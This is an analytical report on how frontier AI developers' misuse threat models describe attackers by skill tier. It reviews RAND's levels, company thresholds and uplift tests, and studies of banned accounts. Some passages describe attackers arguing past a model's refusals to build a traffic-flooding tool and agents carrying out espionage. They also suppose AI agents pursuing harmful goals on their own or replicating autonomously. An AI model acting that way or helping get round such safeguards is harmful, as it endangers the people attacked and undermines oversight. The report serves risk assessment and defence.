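# Actor types missing from standard AI misuse threat models

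## How AI misuse assessments describe attackers

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into a hospital's computers or to make a weapon. Before releasing a new model, the largest AI developers try to estimate how much it would help an attacker do this. The estimate depends heavily on which attacker they have in mind. A chemistry student with a grudge and a military intelligence service need different kinds of help, so a model that adds nothing for one may add a great deal for the other.

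In a threat model, developers set out who might cause harm, by what steps and with what help from AI, and estimate how bad the result would be. The actor profile is the part that describes the attacker's skill, resources, access and aims. Published frameworks give most of the space to skill and resources. Developers usually assign the attacker to one of several skill tiers, which range from novice to state. Some real attackers don't fit any tier well, so the way developers define the tiers deserves close attention.

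AI misuse assessments are meant to estimate uplift, or how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. A chatbot that explains why an experiment failed gives knowledge uplift, because it provides information or advice that the person must still act on. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, can give execution uplift because it does the work itself.

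After choosing an attacker, a developer asks what stops that attacker today and how capable a model would have to be to remove that obstacle. That level of capability is a capability threshold if the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of a model, such as refusals, misuse detectors, account checks and bans. A frontier safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. Nobody can directly observe that a model has crossed a threshold, so developers choose tests whose results serve as a proxy.

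### The parts of a written scenario

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how analysts build threat scenarios for cyberattacks. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts typically start by choosing a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, drawing on experts and on past disasters like the NotPetya malware. They then write a scenario that leads to that outcome. It should specify the threat actor, the vulnerabilities the actor exploits, the attack techniques, the stages of the "kill chain" (the steps an attacker has to complete) and the estimated impact. The analysts also state their assumptions about which tools, skills and resources the attack needs and how capable the actor is, on a range from novices to "advanced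 persistent threat" groups, the patient and well-funded teams that states often run.

Suppose the actor is a small criminal gang that can already send convincing fraudulent emails but has nobody who can write malware. The target is a regional hospital network with out-of-date software, and the impact is a week of cancelled operations. The Forum calls the gang's inability to write malware a bottleneck and advises developers to direct their safety resources to such bottlenecks. A state agency with the same target would already have malware and might need only more staff hours. The choice of actor therefore determines which model ability a developer measures, and developers don't test for the bottlenecks of actors they leave out of the threat model.

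The Forum lists thresholds that developers can base on training compute, estimated risk, capability or outcomes. Most members chose capability thresholds for cyber risk, since capability is easier to measure than risk and is a better indicator of danger than compute. Two capability thresholds are common across the industry. A model crosses the first when it significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the second when it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention, so the only person this threshold assumes is whoever gives the model its goal. The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what "significant" help means.

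### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, produced a scale of attacks that AI developers still cite. Its researchers studied how to stop attackers from stealing model weights, the learned parameters that hold a model's abilities. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, senior staff of frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. With experts' advice, they sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC.

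| Level | RAND's label | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
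| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | A thousand people, years of work, up to $1 billion |

The levels rank operations, so the same organisation can appear at several of them. A leading intelligence service works at OC5 when the target is a top priority and at OC4 for routine operations. RAND also treats the levels as points on a continuum, with no sharp breaks between them. Insiders, who misuse access granted by an employer or business partner, share OC3 with criminal syndicates, although their advantage is access rather than the staff and money a syndicate has.

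RAND matched the five levels of attack with five levels of security, SL1 to SL5, so that a company at SL4 could probably stop most OC4 operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) still uses these terms, giving "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" as the likely requirement at two of its thresholds. But RAND designed the levels for theft of model weights and excluded misuse through a model's ordinary customer interface. Most of the people who worry misuse assessors need only a customer account.

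### Novices, experts and teams

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes people with no scientific training at all. "Counterfactual" means relative to a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

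A model reaches Critical in one of two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the most serious class on the US public health authorities' list. Or it can, once connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The human, a novice at the lower threshold, is therefore either an expert or absent from the engineering cycle at Critical.

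OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and the definition doesn't mention an attacker. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, uses almost the same sentence but adds an actor, describing a model that gives substantial uplift "to small organizations".

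In version 3.4, the lower of Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons concerns weapons that already exist. It covers AI systems that can give significant help to a person or group with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The help must be with making or obtaining such weapons and deploying them, and the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's novice, but it includes groups as well as individuals, and it covers obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's wording covers only creating one.

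At the upper level, which concerns novel weapons, the assumed attacker is a team. Anthropic asks whether AI systems can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing these weapons. The test case is a well-resourced team that could get from design to deployment with the model, but would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means, for example, having access only to the best AI models of 2023.

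Both companies sensibly fix their baseline in a past year. If developers compared each new model with the best one already on sale, every release would look like a small step, even if the total improvement across the series were large. The two baselines still differ in substance, because the chatbots of 2023 count as new help under OpenAI's definition but as part of the baseline under Anthropic's upper threshold.

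Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does not specify an actor. As the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so in principle the threshold covers anyone the model makes more likely to do severe damage. However, an outsider cannot tell from the threshold whose uplift the company tests.

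Other members of the Forum do grade the attacker, but their labels are not comparable across frameworks. Amazon's threshold for cyber risk refers to a "moderately skilled" actor, such as an individual with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. In Anthropic's biological threshold, an undergraduate degree counts as a *basic* background. Microsoft has four grades. Medium refers to a low-skilled actor, High to a low-to-medium skilled one, and Critical to either a low-skilled actor who can now exploit major vulnerabilities or a well-resourced expert with novel strategies.

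### A second axis

All of these ladders have one dimension. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page chart from an AI security company, adds a second, the kind of help the model gives. An "expertise upgrade" lets actors do what they could not do before, and a "scale upgrade" lets them do more. The chart's third column, "3rd party tool creation", concerns ready-made attack tools.

| Actor | Expertise upgrade | Scale upgrade | Third-party tool creation |
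|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical | Causing harm given access | Learning that cyber is a possible way to cause harm | Access to current state-of-the-art capabilities |
| Technical non-expert | Running an end-to-end attack | Learning that cyber is a possible way to cause harm | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a cybercrime organisation | Hardened targets | Spear-phishing at scale, scaling cybercrime | Automated attack tool |
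| Cybersecurity expert | Running an advanced persistent threat | Identifying and prioritising targets | Automated attack tool |
| Nation-state level | Genuinely novel threat vectors | Massive scaling of state operations | Automated attack tool |
| AI model | Self-improvement | Autonomous replication | (no entry) |

The chart contains labels but no data, so it cannot show how large any of these effects is. It does show differences that a single ranking hides. For example, a cybercrime organisation that already knows how to write a convincing email gains nothing from a lesson in writing one, but may gain a great deal from sending a hundred thousand, each tailored to its recipient. A test of knowledge would miss that gain. The bottom row is also unusual because it lists the AI model itself as the actor, while every other row lists a person or an organisation.

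### How much harm has to follow

An actor profile matters to a framework only if the actor could cause harm above some threshold, and these thresholds vary widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed the second death threshold but not the first.

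Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for harm. It generally uses "catastrophic risk" for the most serious harms advanced AI could cause, such as threats to human existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition. It is more concrete about novel chemical and biological weapons, where it means events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "severe scale" in its cyber threshold. Unlike the others, Meta includes among its cyber outcomes widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations through scaled fraud and scams. No single scam victim's loss comes near any developer's threshold, so a scammer enters a threat model only if the developer adds up the losses of all victims, as Meta does.

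Severity thresholds limit which actors a framework covers. One that starts at thousands of deaths excludes a lone attacker who could kill five people with a model's help, as well as an extortionist who takes $50 million. OpenAI narrows the field further with five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The "net new" criterion can include unfamiliar attackers, because an outcome counts as new if it could not previously be achieved "by that threat actor" or at that cost, even if others could already achieve it. The last criterion tends to exclude actors whose harm builds up slowly and can be repaired.

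OpenAI sets the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and its safeguards also address many harms below that bar. Anthropic likewise leaves lesser harms to its usage policy. A person who could kill five people may well be refused or banned, but these frameworks set no threshold for harm on that scale, so they include no test for whether a model has crossed it and no commitment about what happens if it does.

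### From profile to test: GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, sets out the full chain from actor to threshold, bottleneck and test. The actor is a novice, and the threshold is High for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice in creating a known biological threat is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down. It then tests the model on these abilities with four sets of questions and compares the scores with those of human specialists.

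| Test | What the model faces | Cut-off | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 350 questions on laboratory scenarios, some with images | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among 36 virology experts | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80%, the experts' consensus answers | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
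| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 protocols that are not available online | 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with doctorates | 48.0% |

The best scores passed the cut-off on three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treated all three models as High, and said that further studies in real laboratories might change the conclusion. It also suspects that two of the tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models.

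The tests do not involve novices. Specialists supply every cut-off, and the model answers the questions alone. The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.6 can diagnose a failed experiment on paper better than most of the specialists who tried the same questions. Inferring whether a beginner using GPT-5.6 would succeed in the laboratory also depends on the bottleneck hypothesis and other evidence, including earlier laboratory studies. A controlled trial that gives some participants the model and others only a search engine addresses this more directly because it measures how people perform with the model, but it is slower and more expensive than a set of questions that a computer can mark.

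An outside assessment in the same system card identifies a type of actor that neither threshold describes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested pre-release versions of Sol and concluded that the model could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with limited computational experience, though its judgement had important limits. These experts are not novices, and the Critical threshold fits them only if they are trying to develop a new kind of threat. The model supplies computational skills they lack, but a scale that ranks people as either novices or experts doesn't account for someone who is an expert in laboratory work and a novice in computation.

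OpenAI considers a wider range of attackers for cyberattacks. Its cyber threat model prioritizes three routes to catastrophe: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. (The losses from the last could be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework*.) The actors are mid-tier states, cyber-terrorist groups and criminal operations, which in OpenAI's view currently lack some of the skill, staff time, hardware or money that the attacks require. OpenAI also designs its safeguards against moderately skilled individuals and small groups with few resources who attack poorly defended targets indiscriminately. The wording of the High cyber threshold includes none of these actors, so someone who read only the framework would underestimate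 how many kinds of attacker OpenAI considers.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised changes to its *Preparedness Framework*, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described as a rewrite. The April 2025 version nevertheless appears to be the newest that OpenAI has published. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still sorts its biological tests into those for High and those for Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdict that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. In biology,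 SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

The reasons OpenAI gave in August for revising the framework concern what future models can do, the environments they run in, and the monitoring and security around them during training. OpenAI did not mention revising the list of people who might misuse the models.

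## What a ladder of skill assumes

Ranking attackers by skill works only if several other assumptions about them hold. Developers seldom state these assumptions, and few security specialists would defend all of them. RAND dropped one by placing insiders on the same level as crime syndicates, and Irregular dropped another by giving the AI model its own row. The published capability thresholds still depend on most of these assumptions.

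### Seven premises

A single ranking of attackers can represent skill, money and access only if the three rise together. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, sorts potential attackers by education but notes that it could also have used wealth or "agenticness". The same person could rank high on one of these scales and low on another. A rich amateur has money without skill, and a junior employee with the right password has access without much money or skill.

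A ladder of skill also assumes that the person holds the skill. When assessors call someone a novice, they infer what that person can do from what they know. This inference goes wrong once an AI agent does the work, because the result then depends more on the agent. Ordinary programming has already moved some way in this direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, reports that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Expertise still mattered, since Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. These were mostly people doing their jobs, so the figures are only indirect evidence about attackers.

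A ladder of skill also places the attacker outside the supply chain. Refusals, account checks and bans apply to people who get access as customers. Employees of a developer or cloud host may not get access that way, and a company that resells access may control some of the checks itself.

Each rung describes one coordinated unit, either a person or a team with a shared plan. RAND gives its units a headcount and a budget. But one firm can build a tool, a second can sell it and a stranger can choose the target. Hundreds of loosely connected people can also each do a small part of an attack, so none of them needs the skill the whole attack would seem to require.

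Assessors usually start with someone who already wants to do harm, then ask how much a model would help. That order is wrong if easy access produces some of the intent. Righetti gives a reason to expect this: a person who thinks a weapon would take a year to make, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to try than one who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance.

The severity thresholds in most frameworks also rest on the premise that the harm worth preventing is a single severe event. That premise is wrong if many small harms together do more damage than one large one, or if damage builds up too slowly for anyone to call it an incident.

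Finally, a ladder of skill assumes that a person is in charge. Even a threshold for fully automated attacks generally assumes that a person gave the model its goal and that this person can be deterred or arrested. The ladder has no rung for an agent that adopts a harmful goal its operator never gave it, or that carries on after the operator has lost interest.

### Expected harm in four factors

A little notation makes it easier to see what a ladder leaves out. The notation is this report's own and not a published standard. For one year:

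Expected harm = the sum, over all actor types, of N × A × S × H

N is the number of people or groups of a given type who want to act. A is the chance that one of them gets usable access to a model, meaning its safeguards are weak enough for it to help. S is the chance that an actor with such access succeeds, and H is the average harm a success causes.

A ladder of skill mainly varies S. An assessor picks a rung, tests how much the model would help someone on it, and estimates how much that person's chance of success would rise. The choice of rung also implies something about N, since there are more novices than experts, and the severity threshold is a cut-off on H. The threshold definitions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't mention A.

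The numbers in this example are invented:

| Actor type | N | A | S | H | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | $1 million | $5 million |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 50% | 10% | $10 million | $50 million |
| State teams | 5 | 100% | 50% | $20 million | $50 million |

The total is $105 million. If a new model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed, their S rises to 1%, their row rises to $50 million, and the total rises to $150 million. A good test of novice uplift would detect this.

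Now suppose that the same model also becomes available through resellers who don't check identity, so A for novices rises to 100%. As people hear that attacks have become easy, the number of novices who want to try one triples. Their row is now 30,000 × 100% × 1% × $1 million, or $300 million. That is sixty times the original figure, but the test of novice uplift accounts for only a factor of ten because the other two changes don't affect its result.

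Leaving a type out of the table has the same effect as setting its N to zero. If 20 employees of cloud hosts wanted to misuse a model, were certain to have access, succeeded 40% of the time and did $10 million of damage with each success, they would add $80 million, more than any row in the original table.

The notation has its own weaknesses. The factors influence one another, as when an easier attack attracts more people. The rows also influence one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen credentials can be used in a ransomware attack, so the harm one criminal does may depend on another's success. The paper also warns that once AI systems can attack at machine speed, the volume of attacks may depend on the systems' capabilities rather than the number of attackers. N would then have to count running agents as well as people.

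### Which factors published models vary

Several researchers have built models of this kind using real data and expert estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They don't include access because they assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters anyone can download). This is equivalent to setting A to 100% for everyone in the notation above.

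Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and placed each on RAND's scale. They defined an OC3 actor, for example, as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. Amateur phishing gained the most from the AI systems of autumn 2025, but beyond that they found no clear link between an attacker's level and the increase in risk. If AI helped mainly by making weak attackers more successful, the increase should shrink steadily up the scale. None of the four factors drove the increase across all nine scenarios.

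Murray and colleagues stress that these results are illustrative. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. Where both made estimates, the humans expected far larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

To keep the number of scenarios manageable, the researchers removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense if attackers are limited by their own skill, but it means the exercise couldn't identify cases where a capable AI agent makes such an attack realistic.

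Righetti models one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Two of the model's six factors, the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow, are the same for every attacker. Righetti estimates the other four (the number of people, their success in the laboratory, their success in the rest of the operation and the rate at which they try) separately for three groups who could afford the equipment: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. In the AI scenario, a future system coaches people through laboratory work and operational planning. The number of people able to engineer a virus and avoid being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly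 chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75% for the higher figure. This is largely because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

So the calculation depends heavily on how many people want to attack, which can't be measured by testing a model. Righetti links specific AI abilities to laboratory success, operational success and the chance that an outbreak escalates. For the number of actors and their wish to cause an epidemic, Righetti enters "n/a" and notes that AI might lower the cost or make bioterrorism more salient. The AI scenario still doubles the rate of attempts in the two less-educated groups. The missing links are partly a matter of evidence, because researchers can run a trial to see whether students do better in the laboratory with a chatbot, but not to find out how many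 people would like to kill thousands of strangers.

The premise about single severe events also greatly affects the totals. Anterola and colleagues sort cyber attackers into five tiers adapted from RAND's and estimate the extra harm if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, through a public interface. Their central estimate is $67.9 billion a year, about 73% of it from the two lowest tiers, through phishing, fraudulent business emails and off-the-shelf malware. Most of those attacks cause far less than the $1 billion in damage from a single incident that California's law SB 53 uses as a trigger. An assessor who counted only incidents above that threshold would ignore most of the modelled harm.

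Anterola and colleagues, however, chose the parameters and fitted the starting values to add up to an outside estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage. They describe the dominance of the lowest tiers as a modelling choice, not an independent finding. The 73% therefore shows how much can depend on whether one adds up small harms, but it is weak evidence of how much harm amateurs will do.

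### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

More direct evidence comes from people who have misused a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. They are a subset of the bans in that period, selected because Anthropic knew enough about what each user had done to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

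Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

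Claude graded technical sophistication from the user's prompts and use of tools. It considered the expertise required, the operator's skill, whether the tools were custom-made and how deep the capabilities went.

To avoid comparing technical sophistication with itself, the researchers then removed it from the total and checked how well it predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was a weak 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Dropping skill from the score left the six highest-ranked accounts in the same order.

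The tasks users gave Claude were more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may come from the scoring itself, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. The top score of 100 went to a group that had used Claude Code for espionage against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The researchers attribute its score to the software it built around Claude, which let the AI carry out and connect many stages of the attack by itself. Building that software presumably took skill, so the case doesn't show that skill no longer matters among the highest-risk accounts.

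The proportion of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see more low- and mid-skill users turning to Claude for live operations as well as preparation, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting serious misuse, the mix of banned accounts would change even if the mix of attackers did not.

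The correlation of 0.28 has several other limits. The data cover only users whom one company caught. The most skilled attackers may have avoided detection, split their work across accounts or run an open-weight model on their own machines. The sample is also restricted to accounts that Anthropic judged bad enough to ban and could describe in detail. Such selection tends to weaken any correlation, just as height would seem to matter little in basketball if one looked only at professionals. Claude's grades for skill are surely noisy too. It may overrate an amateur who pastes in an expert's prompts, or underrate an expert who writes short, lazy requests. Such errors push a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be a good deal stronger than 0.28.

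The score also ranks cases by how much attention they deserve rather than by expected harm. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add the three parts of their score. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Intent is zero, so a multiplied score would also be zero, yet the company would certainly want to know about the case. The drawback of adding is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

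The four-factor notation, by contrast, suits forecasting harm across a population but would be a poor way to choose which account to investigate next. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a misuse team can use skill to decide whom to worry about most, but much less reason to doubt that skilled attackers succeed more often.

### The case for keeping tiers

The practical argument for tiers is that every extra distinction between attackers adds a lot of work. For the ransomware scenario alone, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written rationale, and a study of this kind takes weeks or months. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. An assessor who also split actors by motive, access and organisation would soon have hundreds of combinations and too few experts to estimate them. Skill is also easier to count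 than most other traits. Governments publish the number of people who earn doctorates in biology, but there is no equivalent register for motives such as grudges.

Tiers also help in estimating how many people would succeed at an attack. Most attacks need several steps to succeed, and someone who is good at one step is usually good at the others. If half the people in a population have a 90% chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance per step is 50%. Multiplying that across the five steps suggests that about 3% of people would succeed, but the true figure is about 30%, nearly all of them from the skilled half. Separating the two groups before multiplying removes the error. Anterola and colleagues set up their biological model this way, with a separate success rate for each tier at each stage.

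Tiers also make frameworks easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues matched the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to one actor, a novice with a basic scientific education who uses a known agent. Google DeepMind's text refers only to "low to medium resourced actors", so matching it to a novice takes some interpretation, and the researchers call the agreement "only textual". Still, there would be little to compare without some shared idea of a novice.

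A common ladder also shows which rungs get too little attention. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a specialist at a British think tank, complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. almauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They are criticizing how companies use the ladder, which would be hard to do without one.

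The best argument for tiers is that a developer may not need to know exactly who is attacking. If a safeguard defeats a well-funded team of experts, it should also defeat a teenager, a disorganised online group or a graduate student. Developers could then choose the strongest attacker they have the resources to defend against, build safeguards for that attacker and treat everyone weaker as covered.

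### Does stopping a strong attacker stop weaker ones?

A defense that stops a skilled actor often stops a less skilled one too when both have to get past the same obstacle. A refusal that holds up against professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system's safeguards) will usually hold up against a novice who tries a few of the same tricks. Security around model weights that keeps out an intelligence service should also keep out amateurs. A patch for a software flaw works regardless of who tries to exploit it.

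Weak and strong attackers often use different methods, though. In Murray and colleagues' scenarios, the amateurs trick people with emails, the crime syndicates break in through flaws in public-facing software, and the leading states use malware that keeps changing its form. A developer could make a model refuse every request for advanced malware without stopping it from helping with the emails. Requests for the emails are also harder to refuse, because a fraudulent invoice looks much like a real one.

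Safeguards that look for signs of expertise can also miss the highest-risk actors. The group that Anthropic scored highest used a fairly ordinary number of techniques, and Guru and colleagues say that the highest-risk actors often look ordinary in the type and volume of their activity. Anthropic has started building detectors for long chains of autonomous actions instead.

Controls on access depend even less on skill. Developers increasingly reserve their most dangerous cyber capabilities for vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, to keep the extra harm in their model below $1 billion a year, such a scheme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This figure, like their others, is only illustrative. An auditor would need to measure how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often accounts get hijacked, and how often someone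 buys access on another person's behalf. A scheme could turn away every foreign intelligence officer who applied under a real name and still fail because of a careless customer. An insider who already has an account never goes through the check.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of state teams and 99% of novices, so it does work better against less skilled attackers. With the populations from the invented table, an average of 0.5 state teams and 100 novices would get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each novice can do with the model's help, which a test against the stronger attacker doesn't measure.

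*Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk in the journal *Health Security*, contains a simple model of how numbers and skill trade off. Its attackers differ in power, with a few very powerful ones and many weak ones, and each must complete a chain of independent steps. When the chain is long, the likeliest culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly overtake them. A simplified version with invented numbers has 10 strong groups that succeed at each step 95% of the time and 10,000 weak actors that succeed half the time:

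| Steps in the attack | Expected successes by strong groups | Expected successes by weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 312 |

When a task takes twenty steps, an assessor could ignore the weak actors and miss almost none of the successes. If an AI agent reliably took over ten of those steps, the weak actors would already account for most of the successes without having become more skilled. A ladder that was accurate before the agent arrived would then lead the assessor to focus on the strong actors instead of the weak ones.

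This depends on which steps the agent takes over. In the same paper's model, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an attacker most, so removing ten easy steps may change little. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where much of the difficulty lies in obtaining materials and doing physical laboratory work. While those obstacles remain, large gains in knowledge may barely raise the overall chance of success, unless the attacker has several ways around them. Cyberattacks have fewer such obstacles, because an agent with a command line can attempt most of the steps itself. A ladder based on human skill will therefore probably become misleading sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

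## Low-skill operators who direct capable agents

Some people who could not carry out an attack themselves can now tell an AI agent what they want and leave the work to it. An assessor who rates such people by their own skill will expect amateurish attacks and underestimate the damage. Rating them by the agent's abilities instead will lead the assessor to assume judgement and caution that these people may not have.

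A low-skill operator sets the goal of an attack, lacks the skill to reach it alone, and relies on an agent for the steps that are too hard. Low skill is relative to the attack, so an expert in running email campaigns can be a beginner at building the software behind them.

### Where advice ends and execution begins

Most attacks consist of several steps, and a model can give knowledge uplift on steps the person performs and execution uplift on steps the AI system performs. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the person with someone who follows instructions exactly but understands nothing. The step would then fail more often if the original person was contributing skill, but nothing would change if the system was performing the step.

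A person who pastes commands from a chatbot into a terminal without understanding them is hard to classify. Literally, this is knowledge uplift, because the person performs the step. But as long as the commands work, someone who understood nothing would do just as well, so it is execution uplift in every respect that matters for risk. The difference appears when a command fails. If the person can eventually succeed by copying error messages back and pasting in the next suggestion, they are only relaying text, slowly, between the model and the machine. The uplift stops if the repair takes judgement they lack.

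*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026), by Amazon's security staff, describes a real campaign against company firewalls. The attacker's AI services wrote technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and could not debug a failed attempt. A model that recovered better from errors would have given the same person more execution uplift. The boundary therefore depends on the model as well as the person, and moves as models improve.

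Software raises a similar difficulty, because a model may write a program that a person then has to run. Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, analysed prompt logs that attackers had left behind by mistake. In one log, a person with little grasp of programming used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, apparently for use with nearly 2,000 Android televisions already under their control. The model provided execution uplift by writing the tool, but keeping it running was harder, because the model's objections increased as the purpose became clear and the person had to argue past them again for every repair.

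In other cases, the operation still needs a person, even one who contributes almost no skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who got remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences to earn money for the regime. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. The model did the programming, but employers still expect somebody to turn up to meetings. The workers provided that presence and a false identity, which a ranking of actors by skill doesn't measure.

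### Four intrusion campaigns

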